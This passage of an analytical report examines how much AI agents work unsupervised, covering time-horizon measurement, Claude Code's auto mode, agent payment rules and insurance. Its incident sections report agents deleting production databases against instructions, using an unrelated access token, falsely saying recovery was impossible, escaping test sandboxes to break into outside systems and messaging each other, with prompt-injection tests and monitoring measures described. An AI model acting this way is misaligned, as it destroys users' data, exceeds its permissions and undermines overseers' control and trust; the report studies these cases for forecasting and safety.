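where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is h × 4^(−1/b), so with b = 1 it is a quarter of the time horizon, and with b = 0.5 only a sixteenth.

Horizon estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve, because a single curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of the same length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

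When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months. Using a revised task set in January 2026, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

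The new tasks were overdue because the old set was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The model solved some of the hardest tasks available, leaving few to show its limits, so the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate to eight hours or to twenty.

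The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

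METR's tasks are mostly well specified, with answers that a program can check. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic supported its claim of a deployment overhang, or unused autonomy, by comparing its own data with METR's. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The apparent sevenfold gap compares two different measures, as Anthropic itself points out. METR's five hours is how long a person would need for the task, and the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran.

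Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes, which would close the gap at the extreme. A turn also ends whenever Claude asks a question, so one long task may take several turns. A 50% chance of success is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised, unless failures are minor and easy to spot.

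Other findings support the overhang better. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, though steady product improvements could produce the same pattern. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, but better models could account for both changes.

Data from real work weaken the case for an overhang. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks models managed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The estimates are extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but METR also expects its tasks to be cleaner than ordinary work. If models are that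 much weaker on messy jobs, some of the apparent overhang exists because users correctly judge what an agent can do.

An overhang in programming still seems likely, although nobody has measured its size. It matters for forecasting because unsupervised work could then spread without any new model, if habits or a product default changed.

### Would a person have caught it?

Anthropic bases its main argument for the new default on an experiment with 1,053 paid developers. A research vendor recruited them on Anthropic's behalf for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The developers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the developer approved it.

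The developers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, tested on the same commands, blocked 89%. The breakdown is more telling than the headline:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Developer approved** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the developers caught only six of those. Requiring both the classifier and the developer to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers also grew fatigued within sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

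The developers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and no real system was at risk. People guarding their own company's database may well be more careful. The experiment is strong evidence that routinely clicking to approve fails as a safeguard, but weaker evidence about how well an attentive engineer can do at best. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

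Real sessions showed the same pattern. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows in a live database. But users chose their own mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice and kept manual approval for the riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if users reviewed actions better than auto mode did.

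Two outside groups tested the system by attacking it. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on the same models with all permission checks off succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance comes from the models, and auto mode adds a little. With only 72 scenarios tested, another hundred could well include one or two that work.

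Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe and that auto mode is the better solution. But he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he worries more about attackers than about accidents. In his example, a third-party package tells the agent to download some model files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

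Anthropic's published rules partly address Willison's example. By default, the classifier automatically permits only packages that the project already declares, and it treats running code from unfamiliar sources as a reason to block. But it receives the command without the page that suggested it, so a harmless-looking name could still get past. Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode removes the risk. Wu said that for prompt injection and data theft, the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The experiment supports Wu's claim for obviously dangerous commands, but it did not test innocent-looking ones like those in Willison's example.

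### Does the default lead or confirm?

For experienced users, the new default mostly matched what they already did. Before the change, people with hundreds of sessions were using full auto-approve in over 40% of them, and many others had written rules to the same effect. For anyone who had been running with no checks, auto mode added one. Some companies had also moved early, including Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. It ran research agents overnight in auto mode and had engineers review the finished code in the morning. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) explains that auto mode is appealing because approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

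For new users, the default changed before their behavior did. They had used full auto-approve in only about a fifth of their sessions, but a new user who never opens the settings now starts without manual approval. Employers can speed up this shift. For example, Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The October extension to most Claude apps may matter more than the August change, because it reaches people who are not programmers and had less time to form habits.

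Nearly everyone at Anthropic was using auto mode by July, at least a few weeks before it became the default for customers. The gap could be much longer, since staff may have switched well before July. It is rare to be able to date the use of the same feature both inside and outside a company.

It is harder to establish whether other developers followed the same path. OpenAI's Codex had two comparable modes by July 2026. In Auto-review, an AI checks actions, while Full Access runs without that check. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on a GPT-5.6 model succeeded 5.83% of the time in Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access, though OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly afterwards. We can't infer how many people use a mode from the fact that it exists, and comparing the timing would require the dates when Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot changed their defaults for new users. Until those dates are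 known, the Claude Code sequence is evidence about only one company.

Before August 2026, users had to choose to run Claude Code without manual approval, so the share of sessions run that way was a fair measure of trust. Since the default changed, that share also includes users who never changed the setting. A jump in late August would therefore mostly reflect the new default, not greater confidence in agents. Better measures now are how many users switch back to manual approval and how often those who stay in auto mode interrupt Claude Code.

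## Incidents: deleted databases and the intrusions of 2026

When an agent does damage, people usually try to find out what it had access to and who was supervising it. Incidents can therefore reveal unsupervised work that no company had reported. Two database deletions revealed such work among ordinary customers, and a series of intrusions in 2026 revealed it in the AI companies' own tests.

### Two deleted databases

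In July 2025 the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform, deleted the live database of an app it was building for Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The agent could change both the app's code and its live database. Lemkin had already declared a code freeze and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) reports another instruction, to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

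Lemkin paid close attention to the project and posted about it daily, but he discovered the deletion only afterwards, on the project's ninth day according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody approved the deletion or saw it happen, so it counts as unsupervised. The freeze was an instruction in a chat, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it.

Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature covering database changes. Replit's chief executive apologised. The company then separated development databases from live ones and made rollback safer. These changes limited the damage an agent could do, but did not require more human approval.

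PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when a login problem stopped it. According to bubbles.town, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

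*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds. Anyone watching would have had little chance to stop it. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too, leaving a three-month-old copy. PocketOS had 30 hours of disruption before Railway helped recover the data. Railway also introduced a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

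PocketOS, like Lemkin, had given its agent explicit rules against what it went on to do. If a researcher had asked either customer beforehand how much autonomy their agent had, they would have understated it, because the agent's access allowed far more than its instructions did.

Both losses became public within about a day because the founders posted about them on X. Other victims may restore their data and say nothing. They may not file an insurance claim either, because cyber policies tend to assume that an intruder caused the loss (Salangsang, 2026, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*).

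### Agents in other organisations' systems

During 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests to measure the most a model can do, and usually run them in a sandbox that is supposed to have no internet connection.

OpenAI's agents were working on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. On 8 July they exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet, then looked for answers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

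Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, but only because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems. Staff connected the two cases on 20 July and disclosed them on 21 July.

Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led staff to a test run that was probing the research network, and they let it continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and they took the service offline and made fixes. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents got out again the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident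 and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. Staff were therefore watching parts of the system, but nobody was following the agents' activity as a whole.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the review began on 23 July and found three cases the next day, the earliest from April. In one, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's production data. In another, it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The two victims Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything. A further search in August found a fourth case, from January.

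Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Willison (2026), who keeps a log of such cases, Google had known since July but said nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google explained that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it became public | Approximate lag |
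|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 | Eight months |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April 2026 onwards | 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Up to four months |
| Google | May 2026 | By July 2026 | 18 September 2026 | Four months |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | Ten days |
| Meta | Not known | Not known | 5 August 2026 | Not known |

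The lags reversed the apparent order of events. OpenAI's case was the latest of the four with known dates but became public first, and the earliest did not become public until September. Agents had been getting into outside systems since at least January, but someone relying on the news would have thought the intrusions began suddenly in the summer.

The table is also incomplete. In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software repository, in May. In October the Wikimedia Foundation found unauthorised activity by OpenAI agents on its sites, including edits that apparently began on 12 May. Developers disclose most such cases voluntarily. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations and standards for testing and containment.

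Pistillo and colleagues treat the 2026 incidents as the first real-world losses of control, all originating in internal deployment. That describes OpenAI's case well, but all four of Anthropic's cases arose in tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, which also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models got out. At Anthropic and Meta, a configuration error had left the internet connection open, so the agents did not have to break out.

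The causes of an incident can be harder to establish than its dates. In July, Anthropic considered its cases closer to operational failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and often said they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said. When researchers edited the record of one case to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

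### What the companies paused

Incidents can also reduce autonomy, at least for a while. Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work resume. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

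OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the intrusion and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The pause is therefore an imperfect measure of how a company responds to an incident alone.

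Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August, its cyber evaluations and most of the training were running again.

When the work resumed, AI did most of the additional checking. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new system uses automated detectors and investigators, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The agents are controlled much more closely than before, but most of their work is still unsupervised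 in the sense used here, because people step in only after an alert.

The pauses also did not reverse the growth in agent runtime at OpenAI. A forecaster should therefore record what a company stopped, for how long, and what it changed before restarting. Some changes may lead to more unsupervised work. Railway's delay on deletions, for example, makes an agent's mistakes easier to undo, which gives customers less reason to check each step.

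### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how much agents work, how often they go wrong and how many of the failures someone reports:

reported incidents = agent-hours × incidents per agent-hour × share reported

A rise in the count could come from any of the three. In this invented example, reported incidents double while agents become less likely to cause one:

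| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 50 million |
| Reported incidents | 20 | 40 |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that people reported a quarter of all incidents in the first year and half in the second. The true number of incidents would then be 80 in both years, so the whole increase in the count would be due to better reporting. The true rate would have fallen from 8 to 1.6 per million agent-hours.

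Changes in reporting inflated the count of intrusions in 2026. Anthropic looked for intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed one, and Google confirmed its own after a newspaper asked. Several of the year's intrusions also trace back to one testing firm, so they are weaker evidence of a general trend than the same number of unrelated cases.

Public databases do not solve these problems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news articles. It has two entries for Meta's single incident. One, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), classes the event as harm to property, while the other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), reports that no damage occurred. The monitor also has an entry for OpenAI's pause, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026),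 so a safety measure can raise the count.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the Replit loss as number 1152, PocketOS as 1469 and Meta's intrusion as 1649. If the numbers follow the order in which cases were added, and entries appeared soon after the events, the catalogue grew by about 34 cases a month between the first two and about 53 between the last two. But it covers every kind of AI incident, and neither it nor the OECD appears to publish a separate total for agents. It also dates Meta's case to 5 August, the day of the disclosure, so its dates are unreliable for working out the order of events.

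A rate is more useful than a count, but it depends on the denominator. Anthropic's first review found six runs involved in intrusions among 141,006 that could have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. After finding a fourth case, which involved one more run, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, although they describe almost the same incidents. The first is closer to the risk in a hacking test with an accidental internet connection, and the second is closer to the risk across a large and varied set of agent work.

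The rate can be far higher under other conditions. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in two hacking challenges, with the developers' cyber safeguards off. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. As far as the institute knows, none of the actions succeeded.

### Existing autonomy and warnings of more

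The Replit and PocketOS losses are coincident or lagging indicators of autonomy that customers had already given their agents, partly without realising it. The agents had the access they needed before they deleted the databases, and a forecaster could in principle have found this out beforehand by examining their permissions.

In Anthropic's cases, the test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, with no human input between actions. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of transcripts from such tests, automatically and after the fact. Agents with strong hacking skills were therefore already working unsupervised for long periods before the open internet connection brought the practice to light.

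In OpenAI's incident, agents got past controls meant to contain them and cooperated across tasks that OpenAI had intended to keep separate. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. People who run those models may not use comparable safeguards.

The immediate risk is smaller for customers of the large developers. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its released products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found that the classifiers behind auto mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. Newer models also behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time.

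The minor violations before the intrusion were the most useful warnings. OpenAI staff saw agents using the internet without permission more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, but the public learned of this only in August. Regular reports of blocked escapes and unexpected internet access would give forecasters an earlier signal than a count of successful break-ins.

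## Contracts: rules for purchases an agent makes with no person present

The access token that let an agent delete PocketOS's database carried more authority than its owner realised. Payment companies have to define an agent's authority more precisely, because someone must bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. Their rules have to distinguish purchases a person approved at the time from those a person only gave instructions for in advance. Payments are therefore the clearest case for studying how contracts treat unsupervised agents.

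### Why card payments did not fit agents

*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that card networks traditionally recognise two types of payment. In a cardholder-initiated payment, the customer takes part and proves their identity at the moment of purchase. In a merchant-initiated payment, such as a subscription renewal, the shop charges a stored card under permission the customer gave earlier. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy something when its price falls, and a week later the agent finds it for less at a shop the customer has never used. This payment fits neither type, because the customer is absent and the shop has no earlier permission to charge the card.

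Security checks add a practical obstacle. The bank's system detects that the request comes from an internet address in a data centre, with no typing or screen movement, so it requires a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment fails.

Programmers could turn off Claude Code's permission prompts themselves, but shoppers needed payment networks, banks and shops to change their systems before agents could reliably buy things alone. An agent that works through the customer's own browser and account doesn't need those changes, because it looks like the customer. This practice is at issue in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity.

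### How Google's protocol records authority in advance

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, on 16 September 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The AP2 roadmap limited the first version to purchases with the user present. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added "Human Not Present" payments, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards.

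The protocol relies on *mandates*, digitally signed records that no one can alter undetected. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Both start out "open", as a list of conditions, and become "closed" when they refer to one specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase made in the user's absence as follows:

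1. The user sets a task, such as buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale.
2. The agent drafts the open mandates. Their conditions can restrict the shops, the items, the price, the dates, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the conditions to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint, for example. This screen must run ordinary code, not a language model, so that the agent can't misrepresent what the user is signing. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, which stops other agents from using them. The user then leaves.
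4. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed description of it. The agent closes both mandates with its own key and ties them to that basket.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's conditions and issues a payment token. The shop checks the basket in the same way, and its payment processor confirms that the payment and basket match.
6. The processor and the shop issue signed receipts, which can serve with the mandates as evidence in a dispute.

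In the documentation's worked example, the user authorises the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent pays $199. The concert example is harder because none of the standard conditions covers "near the stage". Developers can define new conditions, and a shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to come back and approve the purchase, which then becomes an ordinary purchase with a person present.

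AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* makes it possible to tell afterwards whether the user was present for a purchase. The closed mandates normally carry the user's signature if the user was present and the agent's if not. Companies that process these payments could therefore calculate the share of purchases made with no person present, which would be a far more direct measure than any available for programming. None of them appears to publish this figure.

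AP2 classes both narrow and broad mandates as "Human Not Present", so a forecaster counting them would also want to know how broad they are. A mandate that gives an agent an hour to buy one named pair of shoes is almost the same as a person approving the purchase. If the agent instead has a monthly budget to spend at a dozen shops, it makes most of the decisions itself.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

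*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents that month. Mastercard governed them through product programmes such as Agent Pay, so Visa's requirements are easier to establish. Some of the Mastercard details below are less certain because they come from a vendor's guide, Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*.

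| | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | The company offering the agent must enforce limits that match the user's instructions | The user's bank requests a token with a maximum spend, which the network checks before each payment |
| Proof of consent | The company must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions and keep records | The user enrols the agent through their bank, which ties the token to that agent |
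| Disputed charges | The cardholder answers for the agent's actions | The usual token rules apply: the bank bears fraud losses if the token was valid, and consumers keep their right to dispute charges |

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Goodwin, describes the duties Visa places on these companies. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, quotes Visa's rules as holding cardholders responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

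Visa's clause does not settle every dispute, because a network's rules can't remove a customer's legal rights. American law also treats debit and credit cards differently. If a consumer gives an agent the means to pay from a bank account, the law presumes they authorised the payment, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. A consumer who asked for a replacement filter and got the wrong one at double the price might have no claim against the bank. With a credit card, the same consumer can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the shop usually bears the loss.

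The payment system can matter even more. An agent can pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, through the x402 protocol. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 gives the customer no right to reverse a payment.

The hardest disputes involve purchases that followed every instruction. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour between connections to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. Mandates and receipts would not settle the argument, because they would prove only what the user signed. If users bring such claims against the agent's provider, Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes liability between the merchant, the bank and the agent platform as largely unresolved for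 disputes that go beyond simple fraud.

American Express has gone further than the other two networks by committing to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. If the commitment includes unwise purchases as well as technical errors, American Express is accepting losses that the other two networks leave other parties to dispute.

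### Rules, pilots and actual purchases

A published rule shows what a company is prepared to allow, a pilot shows that the system can work, and only transaction volume shows that people use it. Announcements about agent payments often do not distinguish among the three. The only public count of transactions appears to come from a December 2025 Visa press release, cited in PYMNTS's *Visa Prepares Merchants for AI at the Checkout*.

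| Date | Event | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2025 | Mastercard launches Agent Pay | Product launch |
| 16 September 2025 | Google announces AP2 for purchases with the user present | Published standard |
| By 18 December 2025 | Visa and its partners complete "hundreds" of controlled agent purchases, according to PYMNTS | Pilot, with a rough count |
| March 2026 | Mastercard and Santander complete a live agent payment in Europe, according to The Paypers | Pilot, one payment |
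| 18 April 2026 | Visa releases its framework for agent payments | Published rule |
| April 2026 | AP2 adds purchases with the user absent | Published standard |
| 29 April 2026 | Visa expands a programme in which banks test agent payments with live cards | Pilot |
| 2 July 2026 | Visa (2026) announces agent purchases at independent European merchants | Live use, no volume given |

Visa handles more than 200 billion payments a year, so a few hundred controlled purchases are a tiny fraction of its volume. Large numbers in other announcements measure availability. For example, in September 2025 Mastercard planned to enable Agent Pay for all its US cardholders by the holiday season, but a cardholder can be enabled without ever using an agent. In June 2026 Visa added its payment network to ChatGPT, which could in principle let the chatbot buy from any merchant that accepts Visa (The Manila Times,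 *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*, 2026). The July purchases involved more than 30 card issuers but only four merchants, according to TinyFish.

It is also unclear how many of these purchases happened while the cardholder was absent. For the July purchases, cardholders confirmed their identity with a passkey, a login method that typically uses a fingerprint or face scan. The passkey shows that the cardholder was present at some point, but not whether the agent bought the item seconds later or the following week.

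Visa published its rules after its first pilots and about eleven weeks before it announced purchases at independent merchants. That lead is short but useful, because purchases by agents were still rare when the rules came out.

### A law that was decades early

American law accepted contracts made without human review long before AI agents existed. In 1999, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Every state except New York, which has its own statute, has since adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to one, without review by an individual.

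Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, for example when a customer clicks a button knowing that the website will complete the sale. The section leaves the terms of the contract to other law. A contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it, but the section does not settle whether an agent exceeded its instructions.

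Another part of the act covers mistakes, but it mostly protects people dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A person who makes an error in such a transaction can sometimes cancel it if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025) includes errors of this kind among the legal issues for agent payments. The rule does not help a user whose own agent made the error.

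The drafters had simpler automation in mind, such as programs that reorder stock when it runs low. In their official comments, they foresaw that AI might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. But unsupervised purchasing did not spread for more than 25 years after section 14 was written, so the rule was a poor indicator that it was about to.

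Section 14 gave permission to everyone at once, whether or not they planned to use it, whereas a building permit covers one planned project. It also removed one obstacle but left bigger ones, because agents were not yet capable enough and payment systems could not recognise them. Visa's rules are a better guide to timing because companies had to register and adapt their systems to follow them. That costs money, which suggests that the companies expect customers.

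### Human review in other contracts

Some standard terms outside payments still require human review. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as credit, employment and medicine, without human review. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output in fields such as law, healthcare and finance before it is final. In September 2025 Anthropic specified that this requirement applies to output for consumers and not to dealings between businesses. Of these examples, this change comes closest to removing human review from a contract. But Anthropic called it a clarification, so it may only have confirmed what business customers were already doing.

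Public procurement terms tend to be weaker. The EU's model clauses for public buyers of high-risk AI, updated in March 2025, require the supplier to design a system that people can effectively oversee. A supplier can meet that requirement even if the buyer never assigns anyone to oversee the system.

A review clause is poor evidence that anyone reviews the work carefully, because professionals who must sign off on hundreds of documents may develop approval fatigue. The clause more predictably affects liability, because a customer who skips the review breaks the contract and will find it harder to blame the developer.

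Lawyers are also proposing new contract terms. Goodwin recommends that agents pause for confirmation when the merchant is unfamiliar or the amount is unusual. FBT Gibbons advises banks to demand audit rights and indemnities (promises to cover losses) from AI companies, which generally don't have to validate their models as banks do. This advice reflects lawyers' concerns and doesn't show how many signed contracts contain such terms.

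### Which terms anticipate unsupervised use

The best early signs of unsupervised use are the terms an agent needs before it can act alone, such as AP2's open mandates and Visa's registration rules. These terms also become public with almost no delay, since the companies have to publish them for others to follow. Use may still grow slowly, because a standard can fail to attract users, and Goodwin interprets the networks' rules partly as an attempt to slow adoption.

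Clauses that assign losses are harder to classify as leading or lagging. Visa's clause on cardholders and American Express's promise both appeared before agent purchases were common, so they were written in anticipation of disputes. More detailed terms will probably follow actual disputes. According to TinyFish, neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public guides had a separate code for disputes over agent purchases after the July launch. A network has little reason to create one until it has many such disputes, so a new code would mostly reflect use that was already widespread.

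Spending caps may be more informative than either kind of clause, because companies can raise them gradually as they gain confidence. Robinhood's credit card for agents has a default cap of $100 a month per provider, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service. If Robinhood raised that default to $1,000 while keeping individual approvals optional, it would accept more risk from purchases that no one checked.

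## Insurance: exclusions for AI and cover written for agents

A company that lets agents work alone may want insurance against their mistakes. Insurers that pay for those mistakes have a financial reason to find out how often agents make them. But insurers had little data when they began rewriting their policies for AI, and most of the new wording applies to AI in general, whether or not anyone supervises it.

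### How an insurer prices a risk

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its average cost and by the amount of activity. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a pricing formula for agents that can be shortened to

premium = (probability × severity × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − margin)

Exposure is how much work the agents do. The adjustments account for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once.

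Suppose a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a year, one task in 50,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $20,000. The insurer expects two losses a year, costing $40,000. With a margin of 20% of the premium and no adjustments, it charges $50,000.

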